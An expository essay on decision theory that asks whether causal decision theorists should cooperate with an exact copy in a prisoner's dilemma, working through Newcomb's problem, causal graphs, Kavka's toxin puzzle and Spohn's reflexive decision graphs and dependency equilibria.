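# Arguments that causal decision theorists should cooperate with an exact copy

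## The dilemma with an exact copy, and why causal decision theory says to defect

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles in which an act is a sign of something good but does not cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry, it now prevails among theorists who draw that distinction. One of these puzzles is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Causal decision theorists usually hold that one should defect even against the copy, and many of their critics treat that advice as a reason to reject the theory. A few arguments, though, accept the causal standard and still conclude that one should cooperate.

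### The game and the copy

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 as part of the Rand Corporation's research on game theory. Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Without the prison story, the dilemma has two players in separate rooms, who must each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

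| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses the same payoffs for a game between two identical deterministic agents. The numbers are utilities, so they include everything a player cares about, and each player cares only about her own. If a player instead gave her copy's payoff equal weight, she would value mutual cooperation at 4, either mixed outcome at 3 and mutual defection at 2, so she would cooperate under any decision theory.

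In the table, a player gets 1 if she defects, plus 2 if the other player cooperates.

An exact copy is a second agent with the same decision procedure and the same inputs, who therefore makes the same choice, with no causal link between the two acts. The inputs must match because identical programs might choose differently if a lamp in one room lit up to show that the other player had already moved, or if each room had a coin to toss. The cleanest case is therefore two copies of a deterministic program, run far apart in simulated rooms that match in every detail. In a well-known version, each twin has a whiteboard, and whatever one twin writes, the other writes too. A twin who stood to win a fortune by making the boards differ would fail, even though no signal passes between the rooms.

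The copy can be made of different material from the original. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) allows it to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a pattern of beads on an abacus, as long as it matches the original in the respects that matter to the decision. Lewis credits the version with twins to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who discussed it in 1969.

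### Two ways to compute expected utility

The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on doing it. On both theories, a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use.

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

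CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

In the first formula, S runs over the possible states of the world, and the formula weights each state by its probability given the act. That conditional probability is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so it is defined only if the agent gives each of her options a nonzero probability. The second formula is the version of CDT that Lewis published in 1981. K runs over what Lewis calls dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The formula weights each hypothesis by its probability, which is not conditional on the act.

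Against an exact copy in another room, two dependency hypotheses are enough: either the copy cooperates whatever the player does, or it defects whatever she does. Let q be her credence that it cooperates. Then

U(cooperate) = 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q

U(defect) = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better than cooperating by exactly 1 for every value of q, so it remains better if the player revises q while she deliberates. If she becomes nearly certain that she will cooperate, and therefore that her copy will too, she expects about 2 from cooperating and about 3 from defecting, so she has a reason to switch. If she becomes nearly certain that she will defect, she expects about 0 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so she has no reason to switch.

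Under EDT, she should cooperate with an exact copy. If she cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates too, so V(cooperate) is 2. If she defects, the copy certainly defects, so V(defect) is 1. EDT can also recommend cooperating with an imperfect copy. If the two players choose alike with probability r, whichever act she chooses, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so an evidentialist cooperates whenever r is above three quarters. At 90 per cent, a figure that Soares and Fallenstein mention, the values are 1.8 and 1.2. A causalist still defects, because by her calculation defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the value of r.

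The causal values look peculiar. A player with q at 0.01 values cooperating at 0.02, although she knows that if she cooperates she will get 2. Nobody who cooperates with an exact copy gets 0. A causalist can reply that 0.02 measures how well cooperating would turn out given what the copy is probably doing anyway, and doesn't predict what she will get if she cooperates. Causalists and their critics disagree about whether that is the right thing to measure.

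### Newcomb's problem and dominance

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the player would take only that box.

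The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through Newcomb's problem with payoffs in pounds and a player who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction. Taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 950,000, and taking both has 51,000, so an evidentialist takes one box. The causalist argument does not depend on probabilities. Taking both boxes brings in a thousand pounds more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. Taking both therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it is better in every state.

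Dominance reasoning applies only where the states are independent of the acts. A student might reason that studying is a waste of effort if she is going to pass her exam, and also if she is going to fail, so she is better off not studying. But whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Evidentialists and causalists define independence differently. Evidentialists require that a state's probability stay the same whichever act one supposes, while causalists require only that the act have no influence on the state. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box fail the evidentialist test and pass the causalist one, as does the copy's move in the twin dilemma. Causalists can therefore apply dominance reasoning to both problems, and defecting is the dominant act just as taking both boxes is.

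A story that goes back to Nozick gives the argument some force even for people who distrust principles. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the player to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether she sees a million or nothing. The player knows this before her friend speaks, so she may as well take both boxes now. Likewise, a friend who had seen the copy's move would advise the player to defect, whichever move it was.

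In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction does not have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process that could have been used to predict the choice, and the best such process is to put a replica of the player in a replica of her predicament and see what it does. Another prisoner facing the same choice is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction.

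The table above fits this description. The 1 that a player gets by defecting is the money in the transparent box, and the 2 that she gets if her copy cooperates is the money in the opaque one. Lewis also calculated that the two theories disagree only when the agent's average estimate of the process's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is now the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of a thousand and a million, barely better than guessing, and 0.75 for prizes of 1 and 2, the same as before. Lewis would defect however alike the players were, and however sure they were of deciding alike. Because the two problems share a structure, an argument that persuades a causalist to leave the thousand behind has a good chance of persuading her to cooperate as well, and several of the arguments for cooperating were first made about the boxes.

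### Cutting the arrows

Causal graphs show why causal decision theorists treat the two copies' choices as causally independent. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A node with arrows to two others is their common cause, and it can make them strongly correlated even though neither affects the other.

An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) entry gives the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it intervenes on the flame. In the causal graph, this removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat, so the intervention changes how the meat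 cooks but doesn't turn the knob.

To apply the recipe to a decision, the agent cuts the arrows into the node for her act, sets the node to each option in turn and traces the effects forward. In the twin dilemma, the shared program, with its inputs, is a common cause of the player's move and the copy's move, so it has an arrow to each. Both moves have arrows to the player's payoff. Setting her move to "cooperate" cuts the arrow from the program to her move but leaves the arrow to the copy's move, so the copy still does whatever the program was going to make it do. The same q therefore appears in both lines of the causal calculation.

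Soares and Fallenstein object that the operation describes something impossible. Once the arrow is gone, the player can cooperate while her copy defects, but two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must give the same output. They conclude that CDT leaves out a logical connection because it isn't causal. A causalist will answer that interventions always depart from how things normally go (the grill burns with the gas off), and that deliberation requires some such departure. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed that an agent should pretend, while deciding, that nothing causally influences her act. This pretence seems harmless when the common cause is a gene or an upbringing, but it is harder to accept when the player knows that an identical program is pretending the same thing in the other room.

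### The symmetry argument

The most natural argument for cooperating is that the player and the copy will do the same thing, and the player does better if both cooperate than if both defect, so the player should cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein find this argument in work from as early as 1972 and endorse its conclusion.

A causalist can grant nearly all of this argument. She can accept that the two will do the same thing, that only the outcomes worth 2 and 1 can occur, and that 2 is more than 1. But she denies that it follows that the player should cooperate, because the premises compare two outcomes but don't include anything about what the player's act would do to bring either of them about. The conclusion needs a further principle along the lines of "perform the act that goes with the better outcome", which is EDT. An act can go with a better outcome without causing it. People who fly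 business class are richer on average than people in economy, as the textbook points out, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich.

Causalists have a stronger reason to reject the principle. In their example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. In the textbook's toy model, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the agent's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT appears to favour giving up a pleasure to avoid evidence of a gene that she already has or lacks. Evidentialists reply that an agent who feels the desire to smoke already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. This reply is less of a threat to their verdict on the twin dilemma, because a player seldom knows her own decision procedure well enough to predict its output.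 Until she does, her choice is still evidence about what her copy will do.

A gene is not much like a copy, however. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the lesion in their version of the smoking case does not depend on how the agent decides, whereas a twin works through the same decision. They use this difference to argue for a rival to CDT. For a causalist, it shows at most that the correlation has an unusual source, and she will still want to know what the act causes.

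Some defenders of cooperation accept that your choice does not cause your copy's choice. The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagined a double in the other half of a universe, who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. By throwing a stone here, Leslie ensures that a bird dies there. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and conceded that it is not true causation, but held that it is just as good for getting things done. If quasi-causing is not causation, causal decision theory gives it no weight, because the theory counts only what acts cause.

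### What a causalist could revise

Anyone who defends cooperation on causal grounds has to show that the player's choice affects what her copy does, or that she has misdescribed her situation. There are three points in the calculation where such an argument could be made.

The calculation treats the act as the thing chosen. On the graph, the act is below the shared program, so it can't affect the copy, but a choice made higher up would. Soares and Fallenstein note that an engineer who can rewrite one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect. An engineer who writes the program before the copying causes both moves, so on purely causal grounds she should compare the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection. The player would be in the second engineer's position if her decision caused both moves, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's graphs allow, or if she were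 choosing the output of the program itself.

The calculation also assumes that the chooser knows which of the two players she is. But exact copies have the same evidence, so neither can tell which one she is. This may not matter to a player who wants the best for herself, whoever she turns out to be, but it may matter a good deal to one who wants the best for a particular individual, because she might not be that individual.

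The last is how the copy's move is physically produced. The payoff table doesn't specify this, and the calculation assumes a second agent who deliberates independently in another room. The other player might instead simulate her and then do whatever the simulation does. If she could be that simulation, her choice might physically cause the move she has been holding fixed, and she could no longer use the same q for cooperating and for defecting.

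## Spohn's reflexive decision graphs: the decision as a cause

Wolfgang Spohn, of the University of Konstanz, defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years. His 1976 dissertation set out a version of CDT in which an agent treats her own acts as uncaused, and taking both boxes follows directly. He changed his mind in *Dependency Equilibria* (2003) and gave the new argument in full in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). He kept CDT but concluded that causalists had been drawing the wrong graph for Newcomb's problem, and that with the right one CDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

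Critics of two-boxing ask why two-boxers leave with so little money if they are so rational. Lewis answered that the predictor rewards irrationality and a rational player can do nothing about it. Spohn accepted this for years, but by 2012 it sounded "self-pitying" to him. The repeated game also bothered him. In a draft of *Dependency Equilibria*, he imagines a player who faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day she takes both boxes, as CDT recommends, and a predictor who understands her expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. Nothing she does on the ninety-ninth day can improve the last one, so she takes both boxes then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so she ends up with $100,000 instead of $100 million.

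Neither doubt identifies an error in the causalist's calculation. A two-boxer can regret her total winnings and still insist that she did as well as she could with each day's boxes. Spohn's positive argument starts instead from the difference between an act and the decision to perform it.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 in which the reward depends on the decision alone. One evening, a scientist offers the player $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but have no after-effects. A brain-reading device, the cerebroscope, checks her intention at midnight, and the scientist pays according to the reading, whether or not she later drinks the toxin.

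Most people would put up with a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon tomorrow the cerebroscope will have given its reading, and drinking will only make the player sick. She can foresee tonight that she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to, however much she wants the money.

An ordinary causal graph of the story has four nodes. An arrow runs from drinking to how she feels afterwards, and another from the cerebroscope's reading to the payment. Nothing connects drinking with the reading, so abstaining is the dominant act. But the graph has no node for the intention, which is what the scientist is paying for. Spohn adds a decision node, which stands for the agent's whole state of mind as she settles what to do, including her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. A separate action node stands for what she then does. Most authors use "decision node"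 for the act itself, and Spohn complains that this loses the distinction between decision and act from the start. He calls a graph with decision nodes reflexive, because the agent uses it to reflect on what causes her own acts.

The new decision node's place in the graph depends on when she decides. If she waits until noon tomorrow, the node comes after the reading, with an arrow to drinking but none to the reading. Let c be her credence that the reading was positive, and suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness. Deciding to drink is then worth 10,000c − 1,000 and deciding to abstain is worth 10,000c, so she should abstain.

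Now suppose she decides tonight. The decision node comes before the reading and has arrows to both the reading and drinking. If the cerebroscope is reliable, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 and deciding to abstain is worth nothing. Every arrow in this graph runs forward in time, so a causalist who counts all the effects of her decision should decide to drink. On Spohn's account, she then drinks the next day without reconsidering.

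A causalist might accept the calculation but plan to decide tonight that she will drink and then change her mind in the morning, since the calculation gives her a reason to decide but no reason to drink. Spohn answers that someone with this plan has not decided to drink. If she leaves open the slightest possibility of reconsidering, or even hopes that her body will refuse the toxin, the scientist is right to withhold the money. She must sincerely intend to drink, though she need not succeed, since her throat may close in spite of her.

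### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

If two things are reliably correlated and neither causes the other, they presumably have a common cause. This principle goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction doesn't cause the choice, because the player doesn't know what was predicted, and the choice comes too late to cause the prediction. Unless the predictor has just been lucky, something else causes both.

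In 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a graph with a hidden factor in this role. The hidden factor has arrows to the prediction and the player's decision. The decision has an arrow to her act, and the act and the prediction both have arrows to the money she receives. The hidden factor, which might be her upbringing or the structure of her brain, can influence her act only by influencing her decision.

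Eells, an evidentialist, argued from within EDT for the causalist's verdict that a rational player should take both boxes. She knows her own state of mind when she decides, so her act gives her no further evidence about the hidden factor, and therefore none about the prediction.

Spohn drops the hidden factor and makes the decision itself the common cause, a change he describes as "almost shamefully simple". In his graph, the decision has arrows to the act and the prediction, just as the early decision in the toxin puzzle has arrows to drinking and to the cerebroscope's reading.

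The change greatly alters the calculation. Spohn's draft uses a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. On Eells's graph, the decision does not affect whether the million is there, so taking both boxes is better by a thousand whatever the player's credence m that the million is there. If she expects to take both boxes, m should be 0.05, and the expected values are 50,000 for taking one and 51,000 for taking both. If she expects to take one, m should be 0.95, and the expected values are 950,000 and 951,000.

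On Spohn's graph, m depends on the decision. Deciding on one box makes the million 95 per cent likely, and deciding on both makes it 5 per cent likely, so each option has the same value as under EDT.

| Causal graph | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor causes decision and prediction (player expects to take both) | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Decision causes act and prediction | 950,000 | 51,000 |

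The graphs can also be combined, since the predictor might rely partly on the player's upbringing and partly on signs of how she has decided. Let a be the chance of the million if she decides on one box, and b the chance if she decides on both, counting only what the decision itself contributes. Taking one box is better whenever a − b exceeds 0.001. Even if nearly all of the predictor's accuracy came from a hidden factor, and the decision shifted the chance of the million by only one percentage point, that shift would be ten times what Spohn's conclusion requires.

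Spohn therefore needs the decision to explain only some of the predictor's success. In the draft he argues that it probably does. A player who thinks of herself as rational should regard her rationality as the best theory of her behaviour, and should expect a successful predictor to have reached the same theory. A predictor who went by the shape of her nose could succeed only by luck. A predictor is also more likely to observe the consequences of someone's rationality than its causes.

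In the draft, Spohn claims that a player may see her situation in this way. He doesn't say that she should, because nobody has told her how the predictor works. Some predictors plainly don't work in the way he needs. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes feasible versions of Newcomb's problem that need only moderately accurate predictions, and lists age, course grades and place of birth among the information a predictor might use. A decision about the boxes doesn't affect where someone was born. If a predictor used only information of that kind, Eells's graph would be right, and so would taking both boxes.

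### How an arrow from act to prediction appears

Spohn also has to show that his new graph is compatible with the version of CDT he had always defended. His ordinary graphs contain action nodes, for what the agent can do, and occurrence nodes, for everything else. They obey two principles: the agent assigns no probabilities to the acts she is choosing between, and no arrows lead into the action nodes. Spohn still defends both principles in a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*. An agent evaluates her options and takes the best one, and how likely she is to take it doesn't matter at any point in the evaluation. The principles apply only to the agent's own point of view, and only to acts currently at issue, so an observer can still ask what caused her act.

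In such a graph, whatever the act does not influence is also probabilistically independent of it. The agent chooses the act h that maximises

Σ p_h(w) × u(h, w)

where w runs over the possible outcomes for the occurrence nodes, and p_h(w) is the probability of w given that she does h. If no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, the rule favours both boxes. This was Spohn's solution from 1976 onwards.

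A reflexive graph adds decision nodes, and each action node has exactly one parent, which must be a decision node. The graph allows only one because it represents the agent's own view at the time of deciding, and an agent can't regard a question as settled while expecting to settle it again later. Spohn considers a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as firmly decides not to. An observer would count two decisions about one act, but when she makes the promise, she doesn't expect to make the second decision.

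The rules otherwise allow one decision to settle several acts and to come months before them, as when someone plans a holiday. A decision can also have effects besides those acts. Spohn acknowledges that his whole argument depends on this, and such effects are less exotic than the cerebroscope example makes them seem. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a research proposal, he points out that people express their states of mind in words, gestures, faces and emotions, and that others respond to these signs before anyone acts.

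Spohn also adopts a self-knowledge condition from Eells. If δ₀ is the agent's actual state of mind when she decides, then p(δ₀) = 1. She may have failed to foresee this state and may later forget it, but at the time she knows what she believes, wants and intends.

The last condition connects the reflexive graph to an ordinary one through a procedure Spohn calls a truncated reduction. The procedure removes the decision node and then cuts any arrows that lead into the act.

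Removing a node from a causal graph usually means adding arrows, because the remaining variables are still correlated. If A influenced B through the deleted node, the smaller graph has an arrow from A to B. If the deleted node was a common cause of A and B, the smaller graph also needs an arrow between them, normally from the earlier to the later. In Newcomb's problem, this arrow would run from the prediction to the act. When the deleted node is a decision, however, Spohn always draws the new arrow from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came first. The next step, truncation, deletes every arrow that leads into the act, but the new arrow remains because it leads out of the act. In the finished graph, the act has an arrow to the prediction, and both have arrows to the money.

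An arrow in a reduced graph can mean either that one variable causes the other or that a variable missing from the graph causes both. Spohn calls backward causation absurd, so the arrow from tonight's choice to this morning's prediction must mean that the missing variable, the decision, causes both. He describes it as a "shadow arrow" left behind by this common cause, and it disappears when the decision is put back into the graph.

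The same procedure gives the opposite result on Eells's graph. Removing the decision leaves an arrow from the hidden factor to the act, and truncation deletes that arrow. No arrow then connects the act with the prediction, so the player should take both boxes.

Spohn's case for one-boxing depends heavily on the exception about direction. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the act, truncation would delete it, and two-boxing would win on his graph as well. He defends the exception by arguing that timing shouldn't matter. Suppose that someone reads the player's decision now but fills the box only after she has acted. The arrow would then run from the act to the filling of the box without any special rule, and truncation would leave it in place. The decision's effect on the box should therefore also count when the box is filled before she acts.

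If each decision reliably leads to its act, the truncated reduction gives the same expected utilities as an ordinary intervention on the decision node. A causalist can therefore check the result without following the details of the reduction, and the reversed arrow is only a notational device. Spohn needs to defend the claim that a deliberating agent intervenes on her decision, and that her act is only one of the decision's effects.

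Spohn's argument runs into trouble if the player is already certain of her decision. In his graph, only the decision connects the act with the prediction, so she then learns nothing about the prediction from her act, just as in Eells's argument, and taking both boxes is again better by a thousand. Spohn avoids this by leaving the certainty, and everything that follows from it, out of the reduced model. He argues that being in a state of mind determines what it is best to do, and that knowing one is in it adds nothing. This is reasonable for someone who is still making up her mind, since she has to compare decisions she has not yet made. Leaving out the certainty also does not by itself favour one-boxing, because Eells's graph yields two-boxing without it too. But the argument then works only if, when the player compares her options, her decision has already affected the predictor and is still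 open in her own calculation.

### The smoking case

To a causalist, an arrow from an act to something the act doesn't cause looks like EDT. Spohn denies that he has moved to EDT, and uses three versions of the smoking case to explain why. In the first, which is the true one, smoking causes cancer, so anyone who cares about her health should abstain. In the second, the gene case described earlier, smoking is harmless. In the third, smoking is also harmless, but the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoke.

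The gene case has the structure of Eells's graph. Abstaining doesn't affect the gene, so Spohn recommends smoking, as other causalists do. In the last version, the utilities are the same as before, but the decision to smoke raises the chance of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8. Deciding to smoke is worth −7 and deciding to abstain −2, so he recommends abstaining. A simple evidentialist assigns −7 and −2 in both cases, because the correlation between smoking and cancer is the same in both. Spohn counts a correlation between an act and something else only when the decision itself causes both. He claims to be a causalist because all the arrows in his reflexive graphs are ordinary causal arrows.

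The claim seems fair. Two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since Eells reached it as an evidentialist. Spohn's treatment of the gene also shows that he ignores correlations that a decision cannot affect.

His last version of the case is weaker than it looks, because in it the desire to smoke causes cancer. He says that a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. But in the later talk he holds that people do not choose their desires in any good sense of choice. Someone who finds that she wants to smoke has already suffered the harm, and a cigarette would not add to it, so she has as good a reason to smoke as the person with the gene. The case supports abstaining only if the cause of cancer is something she can still decide.

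The same ambiguity arises in Newcomb's problem, because a decision node contains beliefs and desires as well as an intention. If the predictor reads the player's beliefs and desires, which were in place before she decided, they play the role of Eells's hidden factor. If the predictor reads her intention, she must already have formed it when the predictor looked.

### Deciding before hearing of the problem

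In the toxin puzzle, the scientist makes the offer before the cerebroscope takes its reading, so the player has time to form the intention. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the player learns about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. If she decides then, her decision comes after the prediction and can't have caused it.

Spohn says it is misleading that the story has the player start to deliberate in front of the boxes. She may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and only now discovers it. The predictor had observed her consistent rationality and drawn the right conclusion. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to have decided something without ever having thought about it, and that this may be the weak part of his account, but he insists that it is the only weak part. He compares such a decision to a belief. Even before anyone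 asked them, most people believed that no polar bears live wild in Africa.

Deciding what to do in Newcomb's problem is more like working out a multiplication than answering the question about polar bears. The answer about polar bears comes at once, and hardly anyone disagrees with it. People who hear about Newcomb's problem often go back and forth, and philosophers who have spent years on it still choose differently. Someone who can multiply can work out 17 times 23, and in that sense her earlier state fixed the answer she would give, but she didn't already believe that it was 391. A person's habits of reasoning could likewise fix what she will conclude about the boxes before she has decided anything.

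Spohn's own career is an awkward example for his view. From 1976 until around the turn of the century, he argued in print for taking both boxes, and he would presumably have done so himself. A competent predictor who examined him in 1990 would therefore have left the opaque box empty. Spohn could reply that he had misunderstood what his own rationality committed him to, but the prediction depended on what he would do, so a commitment to one-boxing that he didn't recognise would not have led the predictor to put a million dollars in the box.

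The value of taking one box depends on whether the player's state when the predictor examined her was a decision or only a disposition. If it was a disposition that later caused her decision, it is a hidden common cause of the decision and the prediction. That is Eells's graph, in which taking one box is worth 50,000 to a player who expects to take both. If the state already was her decision, taking one box is worth 950,000. The two cases need not differ physically, since the predictor would examine the same brain and put the same amount in the box.

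To justify his description, Spohn needs the player to be able to treat the earlier state as hers to settle now. In the draft he says that she can choose when to decide, and that she should decide early because doing so has the higher expected utility. The decision could go back as far as the beginning of her rationality. The University of Konstanz page for his research project on reflexive decision theory uses the name "commissive rationality" for choosing when to decide.

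In the toxin puzzle this is literally true, since the player can decide tonight or wait until tomorrow. It would also be true in Newcomb's problem if someone described the boxes to her before the predictor examined her. But a player who first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled the box can't choose to have decided last week. She can choose to regard herself as long committed, but that choice comes too late to affect the prediction. If she turns out to have been committed, she has learned something about her past and about the box. So the toxin puzzle supports Spohn's conclusion when the player has advance notice, but much less when she has none.

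### Reconsidering

In a footnote, Neal raises an objection that applies even to a player who had advance notice. Spohn's position seems to contradict common sense, Neal writes, because people can reconsider an earlier view and reach quite a different one. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, the player may have thought about the boxes before the predictor examined her, but once the boxes are full she has ample time, with pencil and paper, to think again. She is free to reach a new conclusion in the ordinary sense of "free", which does not require her thinking to be undetermined.

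Neal and Spohn agree on more than the footnote suggests, since both would accept that an earlier decision can affect what is in the box. Neal considers the time for thought essential because deliberation before the boxes are filled might causally influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then no longer disagree. Neal also discusses a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. In that case the decision would precede the prediction, as Spohn's graph requires. Neal dismisses the proposal because he thinks it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. He and Spohn disagree about whether a player who still has time to think has already decided.

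In 2003, Spohn anticipated the point about reconsidering. He grants that from the outside an agent always has a choice until the last moment, and that it can be reasonable for her to reopen a question, for instance when she learns a fact she could never have imagined. But his graphs represent her own point of view when she decides, and from that point of view she can treat a later act in only two ways. She can settle it now, in which case she intends to keep to her decision and can't also plan to choose again. Or she can leave it for later, in which case she can only predict what she will choose.

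Keeping to a decision takes what Spohn calls commitment power, and the amount varies from case to case. Ulysses knew he would break any resolution once he heard the Sirens' song, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage. In Newcomb's problem the player has no disgust to overcome and need only give up $1,000, so Spohn thinks very little commitment power is needed.

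This corresponds to a distinction Edward McClennen drew in 1990. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes the best present choice given that prediction, as Ulysses did. A resolute chooser picks the best plan for present and future acts together, and then carries it out. In a reflexive graph, the two differ only in where the decision nodes go. Spohn counts this as an advantage because one theory then covers both ways of choosing, and the agent can choose between them by comparing expected utilities. In the toxin case, resolute choice has the higher expected utility because only a resolute chooser gets paid.

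These replies work well against the complaint that nobody can decide anything in advance, since people do so all the time. They are less effective against Neal. Resolute choice comes out ahead when the player compares her options before the prediction. If she compares them again in front of the boxes, with the amount in the opaque box fixed, taking both is better by a thousand. Spohn can say that a player who makes the comparison again never really decided. But then a person who sincerely means to take one box and later changes her mind never made the decision that should have earned her the million, and she may have no way of knowing this when the predictor examines her.

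She needs a rule for when an earlier and a later point of view disagree. In 2012, Spohn wrote that nobody knew the general decision rule for reflexive models. He thought this didn't matter for Newcomb's problem because his graph for it has only one decision node, but he and Neal disagree about whether there is only one.

In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) now offers a rule by which the agent makes a second-order assessment of how favourable the possible changes to her point of view are, and considers it when she chooses a strategy. The research proposal gives the examples of learning, which usually leads to a better point of view, and of forgetting and brainwashing, which lead to worse ones.

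Judged by these examples, the later point of view seems fairly good. At noon the next day, the toxin player has forgotten nothing, and nobody has tampered with her mind. The player in front of the boxes has had more time to think and has perhaps heard better arguments, which people normally regard as an improvement. Spohn treats the assessment as subjective, so either player may trust her earlier self more. But if the player in front of the boxes does so, her reason for taking one box comes partly from that preference. A causalist who doesn't share it can accept Spohn's whole graph as an account of what happened last week and still take both boxes today.

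## Reflexive graphs with two players and with an exact copy

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stake in the outcome beyond predicting correctly, so a player who decides early enough can hope that the prediction will follow her decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a stake, and each has to predict the other. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, calls this a two-sided Newcomb problem and tries to turn his argument for taking one box into one for cooperating.

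Spohn came to the single game through the repeated one. The backward reasoning that leads a two-boxer to take both boxes on each of a hundred days also leads two rational players to defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if they know how many rounds there will be. Spohn regards this result as "an outright refutation" of the theory of rationality behind it. The reasoning depends on the premise that defecting is the only rational move in a single game, so he attacks that premise.

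### Entangled decisions

A player with interests of her own won't respond to an early decision as a disinterested predictor would. Suppose Bob only chose and Ann only predicted, but they had the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Ann would do better by "predicting" defection whatever Bob had decided, so deciding early would gain him nothing. Spohn therefore gives both roles to both players, so that each player's decision responds to the other's and also influences it.

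The graph has a decision node and an action node for each player. An arrow runs from each player's decision node to their action node, and a double arrow joins the two decision nodes. From Ann's point of view, she can settle only her own decision and action, and Bob's are events in the world.

Spohn's ordinary graphs don't allow a double arrow, because causes come before their effects and nothing can be both cause and effect of the same thing. He reads this one as shorthand for influence over time. Each decision node stands for a state of mind that lasts long enough for Ann's and Bob's leanings to affect each other. No arrow runs between the acts themselves, so whether Ann cooperates or defects makes no difference to what Bob does, as the prisoner's dilemma requires.

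In this graph, Ann has a causal reason to cooperate if the two decisions influence each other strongly enough. Let a be the chance that Bob cooperates if she decides to cooperate, and b the chance if she decides to defect, counting only the causal effect of her decision. Deciding to cooperate is worth 2a and deciding to defect is worth 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better only if a − b is more than one half, whereas in Newcomb's problem a difference of just over 0.001 was enough. Two people who have only picked up a few hints from each other's faces are unlikely to influence each other that much.

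### Dependency equilibria

Each player's best decision now depends on how it is connected with the other's, so Spohn needs a condition that both players' choices can satisfy together. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player has a reason to depart from her part in it. The standard version, the Nash equilibrium, treats the players' choices as independent and requires that neither player can raise her expected utility by changing her strategy while the other's stays the same.

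In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann dropped the assumption that players' moves are statistically independent. In his model, a mediator draws a pair of moves from a probability distribution that both players know, and tells each player only her own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying.

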